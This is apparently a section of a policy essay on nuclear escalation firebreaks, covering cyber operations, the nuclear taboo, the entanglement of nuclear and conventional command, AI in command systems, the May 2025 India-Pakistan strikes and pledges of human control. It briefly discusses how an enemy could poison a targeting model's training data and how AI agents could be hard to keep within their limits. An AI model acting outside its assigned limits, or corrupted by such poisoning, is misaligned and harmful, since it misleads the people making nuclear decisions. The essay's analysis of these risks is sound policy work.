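A government can set its threshold for escalation by the weapon used or by the harm done. Hedgecock and Sukin (2023), in *Responding to Uncertainty*, call the first approach means-based and the second effects-based. Suppose malware destroys a power station in one country and a missile destroys an identical one in another, killing the same number of people. On the effects-based view, the two countries should respond with equal force, while on the means-based view the missile is more likely to bring retaliation.

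Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested these ideas in an experiment, which they described for the politics site Good Authority and later reported in a 2019 article in the Journal of Cybersecurity. They recruited almost 1,100 Americans through Amazon's online labour market, Mechanical Turk, and had each read about an attack on a US power plant. The attacker used cyber, conventional or nuclear means, and the attack caused economic damage, loss of life or nuclear fallout, which made nine versions in all (Schneider 2018, *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence*).

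Public support for retaliation did not depend only on an attack's effects. Among people who read that thousands of Americans had died, 42% supported retaliatory air strikes after a cyberattack, 55% after a conventional attack and 62% after a nuclear one. The 2019 article reported that people were less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack even when they considered the attacks comparable in scale.

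Support for retaliatory air strikes differed by 13 percentage points between cyber and conventional attacks, nearly twice the difference between conventional and nuclear attacks. This is better evidence for means-based lines in general than for the nuclear line in particular. However, asking about nuclear retaliation instead of air strikes might have produced different gaps.

Kreps and Schneider also cautioned that Americans had never experienced a cyberattack that killed thousands, and may have been unable to imagine how they would feel about one. If so, part of their restraint came from unfamiliarity and could disappear after the first such attack. In surveys reported in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, Leal and Musgrave (2023) found that Americans generally wanted to answer a cyberattack in kind, but would go further as economic losses and deaths rose. Hedgecock and Sukin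 argue that the important difference may be covertness, since an attacker can more easily hide its part in a cyberattack. If they are right, the attacked country would show the same restraint toward secret physical sabotage, but not toward a cyberattack that a government publicly claimed.

### Cyber operations as a way out

If people react less strongly to cyberattacks, a leader who has to respond to an attack might choose one as a milder option. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American drone, and the United States responded with a limited cyber operation instead of air strikes. The Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (2019), by Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano, presents such operations as off-ramps. Shandler's *Cyber Conflict & Domestic Audience Costs* suggests that voters are so fascinated by cyber conflict that even a minor attack can satisfy their demand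 for a forceful response, leaving the leader free to de-escalate.

The Iranian case is weaker evidence than it looks. The drone had no crew, and Lin-Greenberg's wargames suggest that this alone encourages restraint.

Jensen and Valeriano's main evidence was a survey of 2,993 people in the United States, Russia and Israel. Participants advised Green, an imaginary state in a territorial dispute with its rival, Purple. Both states had nuclear weapons. The researchers varied whether the crisis began with a cyber incident and whether Green could respond with cyber operations. Few people in any country chose to escalate: 5.5% of the Israelis, 9.9% of the Americans and 15.8% of the Russians.

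Having cyber options affected the desire to de-escalate less than would be expected if they offered an off-ramp. With both kinds of crisis combined, 53% of Russians wanted to de-escalate with cyber options and 49% without them. Among Israelis, the share was 45% with cyber options and 49% without them, and among Americans it was about 39% in either case. The better evidence for an off-ramp comes from Americans who wanted a proportional response. Of these, 66 recommended a show of military force when they had cyber options, compared with 110 when they did not.

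Fischerkeller (2022), in *What Do We Know About Cyber Operations During Militarized Crises?*, warns against applying such results to a confrontation between nuclear powers, because no two nuclear-armed equals have used cyber operations against each other in a military crisis. He also found a problem in the survey's design. Participants said whether they wanted to de-escalate before they saw the possible responses, and the researchers had already decided which responses counted as de-escalatory. The survey therefore shows what people who want to calm a crisis might pick, but not whether the other side would see a cyberattack as a calming gesture.

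The menu of responses gives reason to doubt that the line between conventional and nuclear weapons holds back escalation. People who chose to escalate could pick a cyberattack on nuclear command and control. Of the Russians who escalated, 24 picked it, more than picked any other cyber option, although the choices were too evenly spread to show a real preference. Such an attack uses no explosives, yet it could frighten a nuclear-armed government more than a bombing raid. Players in Schneider and colleagues' cyber-nuclear game became more aggressive when they held a similar weapon.

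Officials in earlier American wargames also showed restraint, but they were warier of cyber operations. Fischerkeller cites Schneider's study of six games at the US Naval War College between 2011 and 2016, each with 150 to 200 government experts and senior leaders. In five of the six, players launched cyberattacks only after conventional attacks, and they repeatedly said they feared that a cyberattack could lead to nuclear war.

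Some strategists hope that reversible attacks, which the attacker can undo, would be safer. Fischerkeller argues that they may invite more pressure, because an opponent can read them as a sign that the attacker is looking for a way out. His argument is deductive and assumes that the opponent thinks in terms of resolve. An opponent that also wanted a way out might welcome that sign.

Cyber operations seem most useful as off-ramps early in a dispute, against targets far from nuclear forces, when the leader's main problem is public anger at home. This evidence does not support using them between nuclear powers that already expect an attack.

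### How strong is the nuclear taboo?

The firebreak theory depends on governments recognising the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. The idea of a nuclear taboo adds a moral reason to respect it. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that widespread revulsion towards nuclear weapons inhibits their use, whatever the military calculation.

The clearest recent test is *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026). In January 2023, the researchers asked 1,046 American adults to judge possible US strikes on a Chinese or Russian munitions factory during a war over the East China Sea. Each person compared ten pairs of strikes, which varied at random in weapon, chance of success (65% or 95%) and death toll ("some", "many" or "a massive amount"). This let the researchers estimate how much the weapon mattered when the chance of success and death toll stayed the same.

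The type of weapon mattered a good deal. People preferred cyberattacks, followed by conventional strikes, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and nuclear weapons. They had to choose one strike from each pair, and they picked nuclear strikes in only 32.7% of the comparisons that included one. When a nuclear strike with a high chance of success was paired with a non-nuclear strike with a lower chance, 76% chose the non-nuclear one. Casualties still influenced people's choices more than any other feature.

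Earlier studies had cast doubt on the nuclear taboo. In 2013 Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found that Americans would prefer a nuclear strike if it was more effective than the conventional alternative. In 2017 Sagan and Valentino reported that a majority would back a strike killing 2 million Iranian civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers. A team led by Michal Smetana found in 2023 that Americans disliked chemical weapons even more than nuclear ones.

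Part of the disagreement comes from the options the surveys gave respondents. Allison and colleagues presented a wide range of weapons, and suggest that people may tolerate nuclear use less when they can see several alternatives. The enemy also matters, because China and Russia can strike back with nuclear weapons while Iran could not, and surveys generally find more support for nuclear strikes on countries that lack them. Some of the aversion in the 2026 study may therefore be fear of retaliation. This hardly weakens the firebreak in a crisis between two nuclear powers, because fear and revulsion both discourage nuclear use, but it matters more when a nuclear state fights a country that cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons.

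The respondents were ordinary citizens answering questions online. Allison and colleagues cite research suggesting that public opinion can affect policymakers' willingness to support nuclear use, but a president with minutes to decide will not consult polls. The surveys are better evidence of the political damage a leader would expect afterwards.

### Each government draws its own line

Brodie pointed out that a firebreak works only if the enemy believes in it too. In *Nuclear-Conventional Firebreaks and the Nuclear Taboo*, Watts (2013) examined that belief country by country. He called a firebreak wide when a country's leaders are very reluctant to use nuclear weapons, and narrow when they can imagine using them to solve a military problem.

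By this measure, the United States and Russia had moved in opposite directions since the Cold War. American governments had tried to depend less on nuclear weapons, and in 2009 Barack Obama made their abolition a goal. Watts read Russian doctrine as including situations where a few low-yield nuclear weapons could "de-escalate" a conventional war. He also saw narrowing firebreaks in Pakistan, India and Iran, and possibly in China.

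The strength of the line therefore varies between pairs of rivals and depends on whichever government is more willing to cross it. Schelling assumed that both sides would find the same line obvious, but they may well both see it and still disagree about what crossing it means. An American president might regard a single small nuclear explosion as the end of all restraint, while a Russian commander might intend it as a demand to stop.

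Watts acknowledged that some of the motives he attributed to leaders were speculative. He also thought nuclear use was increasingly possible within ten or twenty years. Thirteen years later it has not happened, which suggests that a narrow firebreak can hold for some time, although it does not refute a forecast about risk.

### Strategic damage without nuclear weapons

AI puts more strain on limits defined by damage than on limits defined by weapon type. Hersman (2020) argued that crises were becoming harder to keep stable as cyber and space operations gained strategic effects. *Nuclear Operations and Counter-Homeland Conventional Warfare* (Sugden 2021) considers how the great powers might come to strike each other's homelands with conventional weapons, at the risk of nuclear escalation. AI software that finds more targets and coordinates more missiles makes such campaigns more effective.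 Peczeli (2025) lists "diminishing firebreaks" and emerging technologies among the reasons escalation has become harder to predict.

The conventional attack that Belmark's general wants at 02:45 would respect the limit because it uses no nuclear weapons, but it would do enough damage to disarm a nuclear power.

Damage is also a matter of degree, which is why Schelling distrusted "some gas" as a limit. A campaign that hits 360 targets a day may cripple a country without any single strike that its leaders could point to as the threshold. Someone also has to estimate the damage, including how many launchers Arvania has lost and how long Belmark's radar will be out of action. In a fast war, software will increasingly make these estimates, so a software error could make a government think the other side had crossed an effects-based line when it had not.

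A nuclear explosion is much harder to mistake or fake. It shakes the ground, releases radioactive material and produces a distinctive flash, and many countries have instruments that detect at least one of these. A forged video could spread panic for an hour, but seismic records from a dozen governments would probably expose it. The main advantage of the old firebreak in an age of AI is that even governments that distrust each other's evidence can establish whether anyone has used a nuclear weapon.

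States can tell whether a weapon is nuclear only after it explodes. Radar tracking a missile may not show what kind of warhead it carries, and attacks on systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces raise similar uncertainty about whether the attacker is targeting the nuclear forces.

Governments have not promised to judge attacks only by the weapon used, either. Kreps and Schneider wrote amid rumours that the United States was about to threaten nuclear retaliation for major cyberattacks. The Pentagon's February 2018 Nuclear Posture Review did keep open the option of nuclear use after "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", including attacks on infrastructure and on nuclear command. Such a threat may deter some of those attacks, but opponents can also infer from it that using only non-nuclear weapons will not necessarily protect them from nuclear retaliation.

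The line between conventional and nuclear weapons remains easy to see, but it rules out too little. Belmark could attack Arvania's launchers with conventional missiles without crossing it, and a government that fears losing its whole arsenal this way may decide that respecting the line is no longer in its interest.

How likely this is remains uncertain. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* warns that much of the writing on cyber threats and nuclear war rests on unfounded assumptions about what the weapons can do and how leaders would react. The same caution applies to AI-assisted conventional attacks, none of which has yet been large enough to threaten a nuclear power's ability to retaliate.

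### Could autonomous weapons have a line of their own?

If a visible line around one kind of weapon helps, states might try to draw another around autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's decision. That line does badly on Schelling's test, even though "no autonomous weapons" sounds as simple as "no gas".

The enemy usually cannot see whether an army has broken a rule against drones that pick their own targets. Such a drone may have the same airframe, engine and explosive as one that a pilot steers by radio, and leave the same crater. They differ in software, which an army can change overnight. Inspectors can identify a landmine by digging it up, but they would learn little from the wreckage of a drone whose operator denies that it was acting alone.

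Autonomy also comes in degrees. A machine may suggest a target, choose one from a list that a person has approved, or search an area for anything that matches a description. Patriot batteries already operated largely automatically in 2003. Any rule would have to permit some automation and forbid the rest, and two enemies would have to settle on the same dividing point without discussing it. They would also have no long record of restraint, like that of nuclear non-use, from which to infer it.

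Public revulsion may not do much to restrain the use of autonomous weapons. Allison and colleagues did not test these weapons, but they mention an argument that such precise systems may be easier to use because they encourage moral disengagement. Their respondents' preference for cyberattacks is consistent with this argument, since people seem comfortable with weapons they think of as clean.

Whether a vehicle has a crew is easier to see, and Lin-Greenberg's wargames showed that people respond to it. But losing an uncrewed vehicle is easier to accept without retaliating, so the distinction encourages commanders to send more uncrewed systems into a crisis rather than restraining them as a firebreak would.

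A narrower line might work better if it were defined by what is attacked. A ban on all attacks on nuclear forces would apply whether a person or a program chose the target, so a destroyed launcher would be evidence of a violation, provided that both sides knew which targets counted as nuclear. If the ban covered only attacks by autonomous weapons, the victim could not tell whether it had been broken, because the damage would not show whether a person or a program was responsible.

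## Can nuclear command be kept separate from conventional command?

A ban on attacking nuclear forces works only if both sides know which targets are nuclear. Entanglement often prevents this, because the same satellites, radars, bases and networks serve both nuclear and conventional forces. The political scientist John Steinbruner was apparently the first to use "entanglement" in this sense, in 2000, according to *Why Is Nuclear Entanglement So Dangerous?* (Acton, 2019). He worried that even a minor war in Central Europe might destroy Russian early-warning radars simply because they were near the fighting. James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has since traced how attacks on shared systems could lead to the use of nuclear weapons.

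### Satellites, missiles and bases with two jobs

American early-warning satellites watch for nuclear missiles, but they also detect conventional ones and alert missile defences. The early-warning radar at Fylingdales in northern England does both too. In *For Better or for Worse*, Acton (2019) judged that Fylingdales was the only American radar of this type likely to matter much against conventional missiles, but he expected others to become useful in this way as those missiles gained range. New weapons can also give the other side's nuclear warning sensors a conventional role. If the United States deploys long-range hypersonic gliders with conventional warheads, Russia's early-warning satellites will probably be its best means of detecting their launch, which gives American commanders a new reason to attack those satellites.

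China's DF-26 missile can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead. American forces hunting conventional DF-26s might destroy nuclear ones by mistake, as Acton notes in Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*. Every nuclear-armed state except Britain has some aircraft or missiles that can deliver either kind of weapon. Communications overlap too, since the American AEHF satellites carry messages for both nuclear and conventional missions.

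Using the same satellites for nuclear and conventional command saves money. But the United States cut spare capacity from its nuclear command system after the Cold War, so it now has fewer backups if an enemy destroys a shared satellite.

### How an attack on a shared satellite could turn nuclear

In Acton's main example, American missile defences are shooting down Russian conventional missiles during a conventional war in Europe. To get more missiles through, Russia attacks the early-warning satellites that help those defences. Washington can now see less of any nuclear attack, and it has to guess why Russia attacked the satellites. Acton calls Russia's strike an "incidental attack" because the harm to nuclear command is a side effect.

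The victim's response depends on what it fears. The United States is fairly confident that enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a first strike. Its leaders might still conclude that Russia was disabling their missile defences to prepare for a nuclear attack, which Acton calls "misinterpreted warning". China and Russia have more reason to fear losing their weapons altogether. If they lost shared sensors or communications, they might feel pressure to use nuclear weapons while they still could. This older danger is known as crisis instability.

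A third pressure applies to states that plan to limit the damage of a nuclear war by destroying enemy weapons before launch and intercepting the rest. Such plans depend on sensors and communications, so a state that is losing these systems may feel that it is running out of time to act.

In *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, Acton (2020) suggests that a frightened state would be more likely to use a few nuclear weapons to terrify its opponent into backing down than to launch an all-out strike. It might also only make threats or disperse its mobile launchers, but even these steps could make nuclear use more likely later.

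### When spying looks like sabotage

Nuclear rivals have a good defensive reason to spy on each other's command networks, since they want to know if the other is preparing to launch. An intruder inside a network may be able to watch continuously, which high-resolution satellites in low orbit cannot do. The trouble starts if the victim finds the intruder's software:

1. Analysts need time to work out whether the software can only copy data or can also disable the network. In a crisis, leaders may have to decide before the analysts finish.
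2. Even if the software can only copy data, the attacker could use the same security hole to send in something destructive.
3. The stolen data may reveal where mobile launchers are, which would help an enemy destroy them.
4. The victim now knows that its defences have failed. A country that hides a launcher under camouflage usually gets no such proof until somebody hits the launcher.

The spying state may have wanted only reassurance, but its victim has evidence consistent with preparation for a disarming attack.

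Acton describes two other ways the same mistake can happen. Software aimed at a conventional network can spread into a nuclear one, especially where the two share equipment. A country can also mistake a third country's operation for its adversary's. In February 1998 the United States discovered a break-in on its military networks while preparing to bomb Iraq. White House official Richard Clarke recalled that officials "assumed" Iraq was responsible, but the hackers were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States.

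Fear of hacking can be dangerous even without an attack. If an ageing computer fails during a crisis, its operators may blame hackers, particularly if they would otherwise take the blame. Governments that fear hacking may also take precautions that create new dangers, such as removing electronic locks from weapons.

Experts disagree about how exposed the core systems are. In *Entanglement*, Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov warn that even a local conventional war could turn nuclear this way, and that Russian officials underestimate the danger because they expect escalation to be deliberate. Yet Acton quotes the same three Russian experts as saying that hackers probably cannot reach the command systems of Russia's strategic forces, which are isolated and highly protected. They considered the radio links to satellites more vulnerable. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (Lindsay, 2019) also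 stresses that secretly taking control of a nuclear command system from a distance is hard. But in Acton's spying scenario, the victim only has to find an intruder, even one that cannot do any damage.

### Would a frightened government really launch?

Kroenig and Massa (2021), in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, argue that the danger of dual-capable weapons is exaggerated. They call "use it or lose it" a false dilemma, because a government that fears for its nuclear arsenal can also negotiate, surrender, retaliate with conventional weapons or move its forces to safety. Launching nuclear weapons at an enemy that can retaliate would invite the attack the government fears. The government also may not have time to launch. If it detects a bomber 100 kilometres away flying at 1,000 kilometres an hour, it has six minutes to identify the aircraft, contact the national leader, make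 a decision and carry it out.

History partly supports the view that a war can stay conventional even when it involves nuclear-capable aircraft or attacks on command systems. Soviet forces fought American nuclear-capable bombers during the Korean War without responding with nuclear weapons. India bombed Pakistani forces in 1999 with Mirage 2000s, which can also carry nuclear bombs, and the war stayed conventional. In 1991 American-led forces wrecked Iraq's command system, but Saddam Hussein did not use his chemical weapons.

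However, the first two cases involve aircraft that could carry nuclear weapons, not attacks on nuclear command, and Iraq had no nuclear arsenal. Kroenig and Massa acknowledge that no large war between nuclear powers has tested the theory. Their argument is strongest against the idea that a calm leader would deliberately start a nuclear war to avoid losing missiles. It is weaker against the possibility that a leader wrongly believes a nuclear attack has already begun, or that a series of alerts frightens both sides. Some of the alternatives they recommend, such as sending submarines to sea and activating mobile missiles, could look to an opponent like preparations to attack.

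The six-minute obstacle also depends on people carrying out the launch process. Kroenig and Massa accept that automated responses or delegated launch authority could in theory allow such a quick launch, but they wrote in 2021 that no nuclear-armed state had such a plan.

Kroenig and Massa also argue that entanglement can prevent attacks. Dual-capable missiles give an enemy more targets to destroy before it can be sure of disarming its opponent, and fear of escalation may persuade it to leave shared systems alone. China may place nuclear and conventional missiles together partly for this reason. But fear of escalation protects shared systems only if attackers take the danger seriously, and Kroenig and Massa think they mostly don't need to. If their main argument persuaded American planners, China's shared bases would lose much of this protection.

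### AI creates new connections

Nuclear and conventional command used to become entangled mainly through equipment that someone had chosen to use for both. Software can connect nuclear and conventional work without a comparable decision, because a file or a summary is easier to share than a radar.

Some of the integration between nuclear and conventional command is intentional. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told a conference in 2024 that advanced AI and data analysis could bring nuclear and conventional operations closer together and speed data-sharing with allies. He also called for research into the cascading risks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*. His aim makes sense because a president trying to understand an attack needs to know what is happening in the conventional war, but the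 same connections can carry errors into nuclear decisions.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired general, explains how errors could compound. He worries less about a machine with launch authority than about the ordinary software that supplies information to nuclear decision-makers. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, and far more outside networks and sensors feed into them or could.

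Suppose an image-recognition program mistakes fuel trucks for missile launchers. A second program counts the launchers and reports a surge. An analyst asks a language model to summarise the day's intelligence, and the summary mentions the surge but not how anyone detected it. Nuclear planners, who may not know that AI was involved, read the summary and prepare options for the president. A rule against AI in nuclear command would not cover these programs, because they are all outside NC3.

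Shanahan is forecasting a failure in nuclear command, not describing a known one. But the false report about a Chinese ship in spring 2026 took the first step on this path when it passed from a chatbot into an official intelligence format.

Two warning programs with separate sensors can still make the same mistake if their developers built both on one AI model. An enemy that poisons the training data of a conventional targeting tool could also corrupt a nuclear one without knowing the two were related. Data centres, like satellites, can serve both missions. An army that bombs a shared data centre to slow conventional targeting also damages its enemy's nuclear warning.

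Staff can spread AI from one mission to another without anyone planning it. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop warned that as AI became a normal part of work, people might use a model built for one purpose for another. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks across several systems with little supervision, could spread AI further. Shanahan expects it to be much harder to enforce limits on what agents do than to give them a task.

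Shanahan wrote that he knew of no evidence that any state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems, but the workshop had already found AI in American early-warning systems. The two accounts probably differ partly because the workshop's definition of AI included older, rule-based programs that combine data from several command centres.

### India's strikes near nuclear-linked sites in May 2025

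The May 2025 war between India and Pakistan is the closest recent case of a nuclear power hitting targets near its rival's nuclear organisation. India struck Nur Khan air base near Islamabad at about 2:30 a.m. on 10 May, according to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025). The base is in the same military district as the Strategic Plans Division, which oversees Pakistan's nuclear arsenal, but the division's offices are more than a kilometre away. India also damaged the runway at Sargodha air base, near the Kirana Hills, where Pakistan is widely alleged to store nuclear weapons.

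The target at Nur Khan seems to have been conventional. The missiles destroyed two special-purpose trucks and a building complex that may have controlled drones, according to NDTV's *Pak Rebuilds Nur Khan Base Section Destroyed By India During Op Sindoor*. Whether India also meant the location as a nuclear warning remains disputed. The Stimson Center thought India might have been sending a signal, but one several steps removed from a nuclear warning.

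Pakistan may have seen the strike on Nur Khan differently. An American official told The New York Times that Pakistan's deepest fear was the destruction of its nuclear command authority (The Week, 2025). The official was describing a general fear, not what Pakistani leaders thought that night. Some accounts suggest that the night's escalation alarmed Washington into intervening, but Vice President JD Vance had already telephoned India's prime minister about the danger of escalation more than five hours before the strike.

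The account of whether India struck Pakistan's Kirana Hills has changed. On 12 May 2025, Air Marshal A. K. Bharti denied that India had hit them and said of the nuclear installations there, "We did not know about it," according to The Wire. Rediff's *No radiation leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan* (2025) reported that the International Atomic Energy Agency found no sign of a radiation release from any Pakistani nuclear facility. The Stimson Center considered the evidence for a strike minimal at the time.

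In August 2026 General Anil Chauhan, India's chief of defence staff during the fighting, offered a different explanation. He said an Indian loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds something to attack, was looking for radars near Sargodha when it ran low on fuel, and that it may have come down on the Kirana Hills by accident. NDTV's *Low On Fuel, Indian Drone Inadvertently Hit Pak's Kirana Hills Nuke Facility* (2026) reports the hit as fact, but Sharma (2026), in *Kirana Hills Strike*, keeps Chauhan's "may have". Nobody has publicly shown what the drone hit, if it hit anything. Pakistan had stayed quiet about the matter for more than a year, according to Daily Pakistan's *India denied knowing about Pakistan's Nuclear Facility at Kirana Hills* (2026).

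Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, goes much further in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). He warns that autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting could attack nuclear infrastructure, and writes that India "launched such an attack" in 2025. He gives no evidence that AI chose the targets. Chauhan's drone did search for radars on its own, but a weapon can home in on radar signals without anything like modern AI.

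If Chauhan is right, the drone caused the kind of accident that entanglement makes dangerous. Pakistan would have had to decide whether a weapon that landed among its nuclear sites had gone astray or been aimed there. India could hardly have explained the accident during the fighting, since its spokesman soon denied that anything had happened. More strikes could also have followed nearby, because India had cleared Sargodha for further attacks even after Pakistan asked for talks, according to The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?* (2026).

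### Separate hardware and networks

The most direct remedy is to give nuclear forces their own satellites, radars and communications. An enemy could then attack conventional systems without seeming to prepare a nuclear strike. This would be expensive, since a government would need two sets of satellites where one now serves both missions.

Separating nuclear from conventional command could make nuclear command easier to destroy. A launch order that can travel over many shared networks may get through even after the enemy has cut several of them. A few nuclear-only satellites would be obvious targets for an enemy that wanted to disarm its opponent. Lindsay recommends redundancy and a variety of equipment as defences against hacking, although both add expense and complexity.

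Separation also would not stop rivals from spying on nuclear command networks. They would have even more interest in a network that carried only nuclear traffic, and Acton notes that an intrusion there could still look like preparation for an attack. Physically disconnecting a network helps but does not make it perfectly secure.

A better goal than full separation is to add a few dedicated nuclear links and keep the shared ones as backups. An attack on shared satellites would still be alarming, but a president who could reach the nuclear forces by another route would have less reason to act at once.

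### Separate data and models

Separating software should be cheaper than duplicating satellites, and designers can do some of this work before the connections become permanent. The Federation of American Scientists workshop noted that much of the American NC3 system was still too old to run modern AI. Its report recommended keeping AI away from the most sensitive functions, such as launch authority. Shanahan wants intelligence staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, and wants studies of how AI in conventional systems could influence nuclear decisions.

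Disclosure is the easiest of these measures to adopt, but an officer summarising a report aloud may leave out the label. Separate models need different developers or training data, because copies of the same model would have the same blind spots even if they were kept in different buildings.

Completely separating nuclear and conventional data would repeat the mistake at Cape Hallam, where the planning program could not read the file on the radar's nuclear role. Conventional planners need to know which targets are sensitive, even if they have no access to the rest of the nuclear plans.

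### Declaring which systems are nuclear

A government could announce that certain satellites or bases serve only nuclear forces, and ask its enemies not to attack them. Enemies would have trouble checking this, because they cannot see whose messages a satellite carries. The government would also be tempted to protect ordinary bases by calling them nuclear. An honest list of hidden sites, meanwhile, would tell an enemy where to strike.

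India and Pakistan have tried a limited form of declaration. They signed an agreement in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of these installations every January. The lists are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether they include anything in the Kirana Hills. Declarations make most sense for large radars and well-known satellites, which a rival can already find.

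### Pledges not to attack NC3

Acton has proposed that states promise not to conduct cyber operations against each other's nuclear forces and command systems. Inspectors could not verify the promise, but each side would be scanning its own networks and could retaliate if it found an intruder. Lindsay is sceptical because cyber operations depend on deception, and making such a promise would be a good way to hide them.

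Acton points to the 2015 agreement in which Barack Obama and Xi Jinping renounced the theft of commercial secrets through hacking. In 2018 an American counterintelligence agency judged that Chinese cyber activity was lower than before the agreement. This is modest encouragement at best, because a state that stops watching nuclear networks may lose its warning of an attack, which matters more than the profit from stolen designs. The two sides would also have to decide whether the pledge covered systems shared by nuclear and conventional forces, where entanglement does the most harm.

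Promises about physical attacks look more practical. Acton suggests banning tests of anti-satellite weapons above a certain altitude, since the most important shared satellites fly in high orbits and other countries could probably observe a test. For cyber operations, he proposes a smaller first step, in which governments would assure each other that only a head of state or government could approve an intrusion into nuclear command.

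### Keeping shared systems off target lists

A state can leave systems that its enemy uses for both nuclear and conventional operations off its target lists without negotiating or trusting anyone, but it would have to accept a real military disadvantage. Kroenig and Massa point out that Russia and China use shared systems so widely that sparing them all would put a large part of their forces off limits. NATO has few troops near the Baltic states, so in a war there the United States would probably strike command systems deep inside Russia to gain time for reinforcements. Acton notes that a larger NATO force in the region would reduce the need for those strikes, though Russia would see it as a provocation.

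Kroenig and Massa would instead warn rivals to expect attacks on shared systems in any major conventional war, and let any rival worried about this separate its own forces. The warning might make such an attack less surprising, but the victim would still have to judge whether a nuclear strike was coming next.

A selective no-strike list is more realistic than a complete one. Planners could rule out attacks on the few systems whose loss would most weaken nuclear warning or command, and require a political leader's approval to attack the rest. Acton wants leaders to receive at least one option that avoids nuclear systems whenever officials propose a risky cyber operation, and the same rule would suit missile strikes.

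The events of May 2025 show how much such a list could miss. A rule against attacking the Strategic Plans Division would have allowed the strike on Nur Khan, and a rule against attacking the Kirana Hills would not have stopped a drone from falling there by accident. Preventing either would require a wide buffer around each nuclear site, but a country could then move its ordinary aircraft and drones inside the buffers.

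## Is human control over nuclear launch a working firebreak?

No-strike lists and separate networks cannot keep every missile away from important radars. When one gets through and a warning centre raises the alarm, a person should still decide whether to launch. Most nuclear-armed governments have promised to keep a person in that role, but their promises cover different parts of the process, and no government has to show that the person could actually stop a launch.

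### What governments have promised

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) counts seven nuclear-armed states that have said "in some form" that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. The other two nuclear-armed states are North Korea and Israel, which does not acknowledge having an arsenal.

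The form varies widely. The table draws on the wordings collected in Kimball (2026), *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, and on *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a study by Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The last row is based on one American official's account.

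| Date | Who | What humans must control |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | United States, United Kingdom, France | "All actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| September 2024 | France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom, the United States and others, at a summit on military AI | Nuclear decision-making, through "human control and involvement" |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" |
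| 2024 | US Congress, in law | "Positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" |
| December 2025 | UN General Assembly | Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), with or without AI |
| May 2026 | Russia | Human judgement plays "a decisive role" in the nuclear field |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi, according to the US Treasury Secretary | "Major military actions" |

The 2022 statement is the broadest of the governments' own promises. In it, the three Western governments promised human involvement in the critical actions both before a leader's decision, when sensors and analysts establish what is happening, and after it, when officers authenticate the order and carry it out. Biden and Xi promised human involvement only in the decision itself. Congress dealt with the last stage, declaring it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of positive human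 action when officers carry out a president's decision. Launching because a program wrongly reported an attack would break neither the Biden-Xi understanding nor that principle, as long as the president made the choice and officers executed it by hand.

Russia's sentence is closer to a description than a promise, although the same document calls the approach "an immutable constant". Russia was more tentative in December 2024, when the commander of its missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical" because his forces had not fully studied even the AI they were introducing for routine work. In October 2025, Su and colleagues found no clear official Indian position, only retired military analysts arguing for human oversight.

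The first draft of an American-led declaration on military AI in 2023 repeated the 2022 sentence on human control, but the version that other states endorsed left it out. According to Su and colleagues, officials from non-nuclear states had objected because they feared that endorsing human control would make them seem to accept a human decision to use nuclear weapons.

### The vote at the United Nations

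The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, 2025). Its central demand, quoted in a United Nations press release, is that states maintain "human control and oversight" over NC3 until they have eliminated nuclear weapons. The Assembly also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that these systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves.

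None of the nuclear weapon states voted for the resolution, according to Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*. The United States voted against it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* links that vote to a wider American objection. The United States had opposed a companion resolution on military AI as a step towards "a global governance regime".

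Yet in its report to the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the US government promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions. It evidently accepts the principle but rejects supervision by others. A government that writes its own pledge can later reword it and can decide what it requires. General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, but this one would have given other countries an agreed text for judging American practice. The Assembly also put the subject on the agenda of its 2026 session, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026).

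### The Trump-Xi understanding of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed on human involvement in military decisions when they met in Shenzhen the day before. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes him at length. He used "SI", for superintelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

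Bessent described the agreement in three ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. The first description covers every military decision SI makes, while the other two cover only major actions. He did not mention nuclear weapons.

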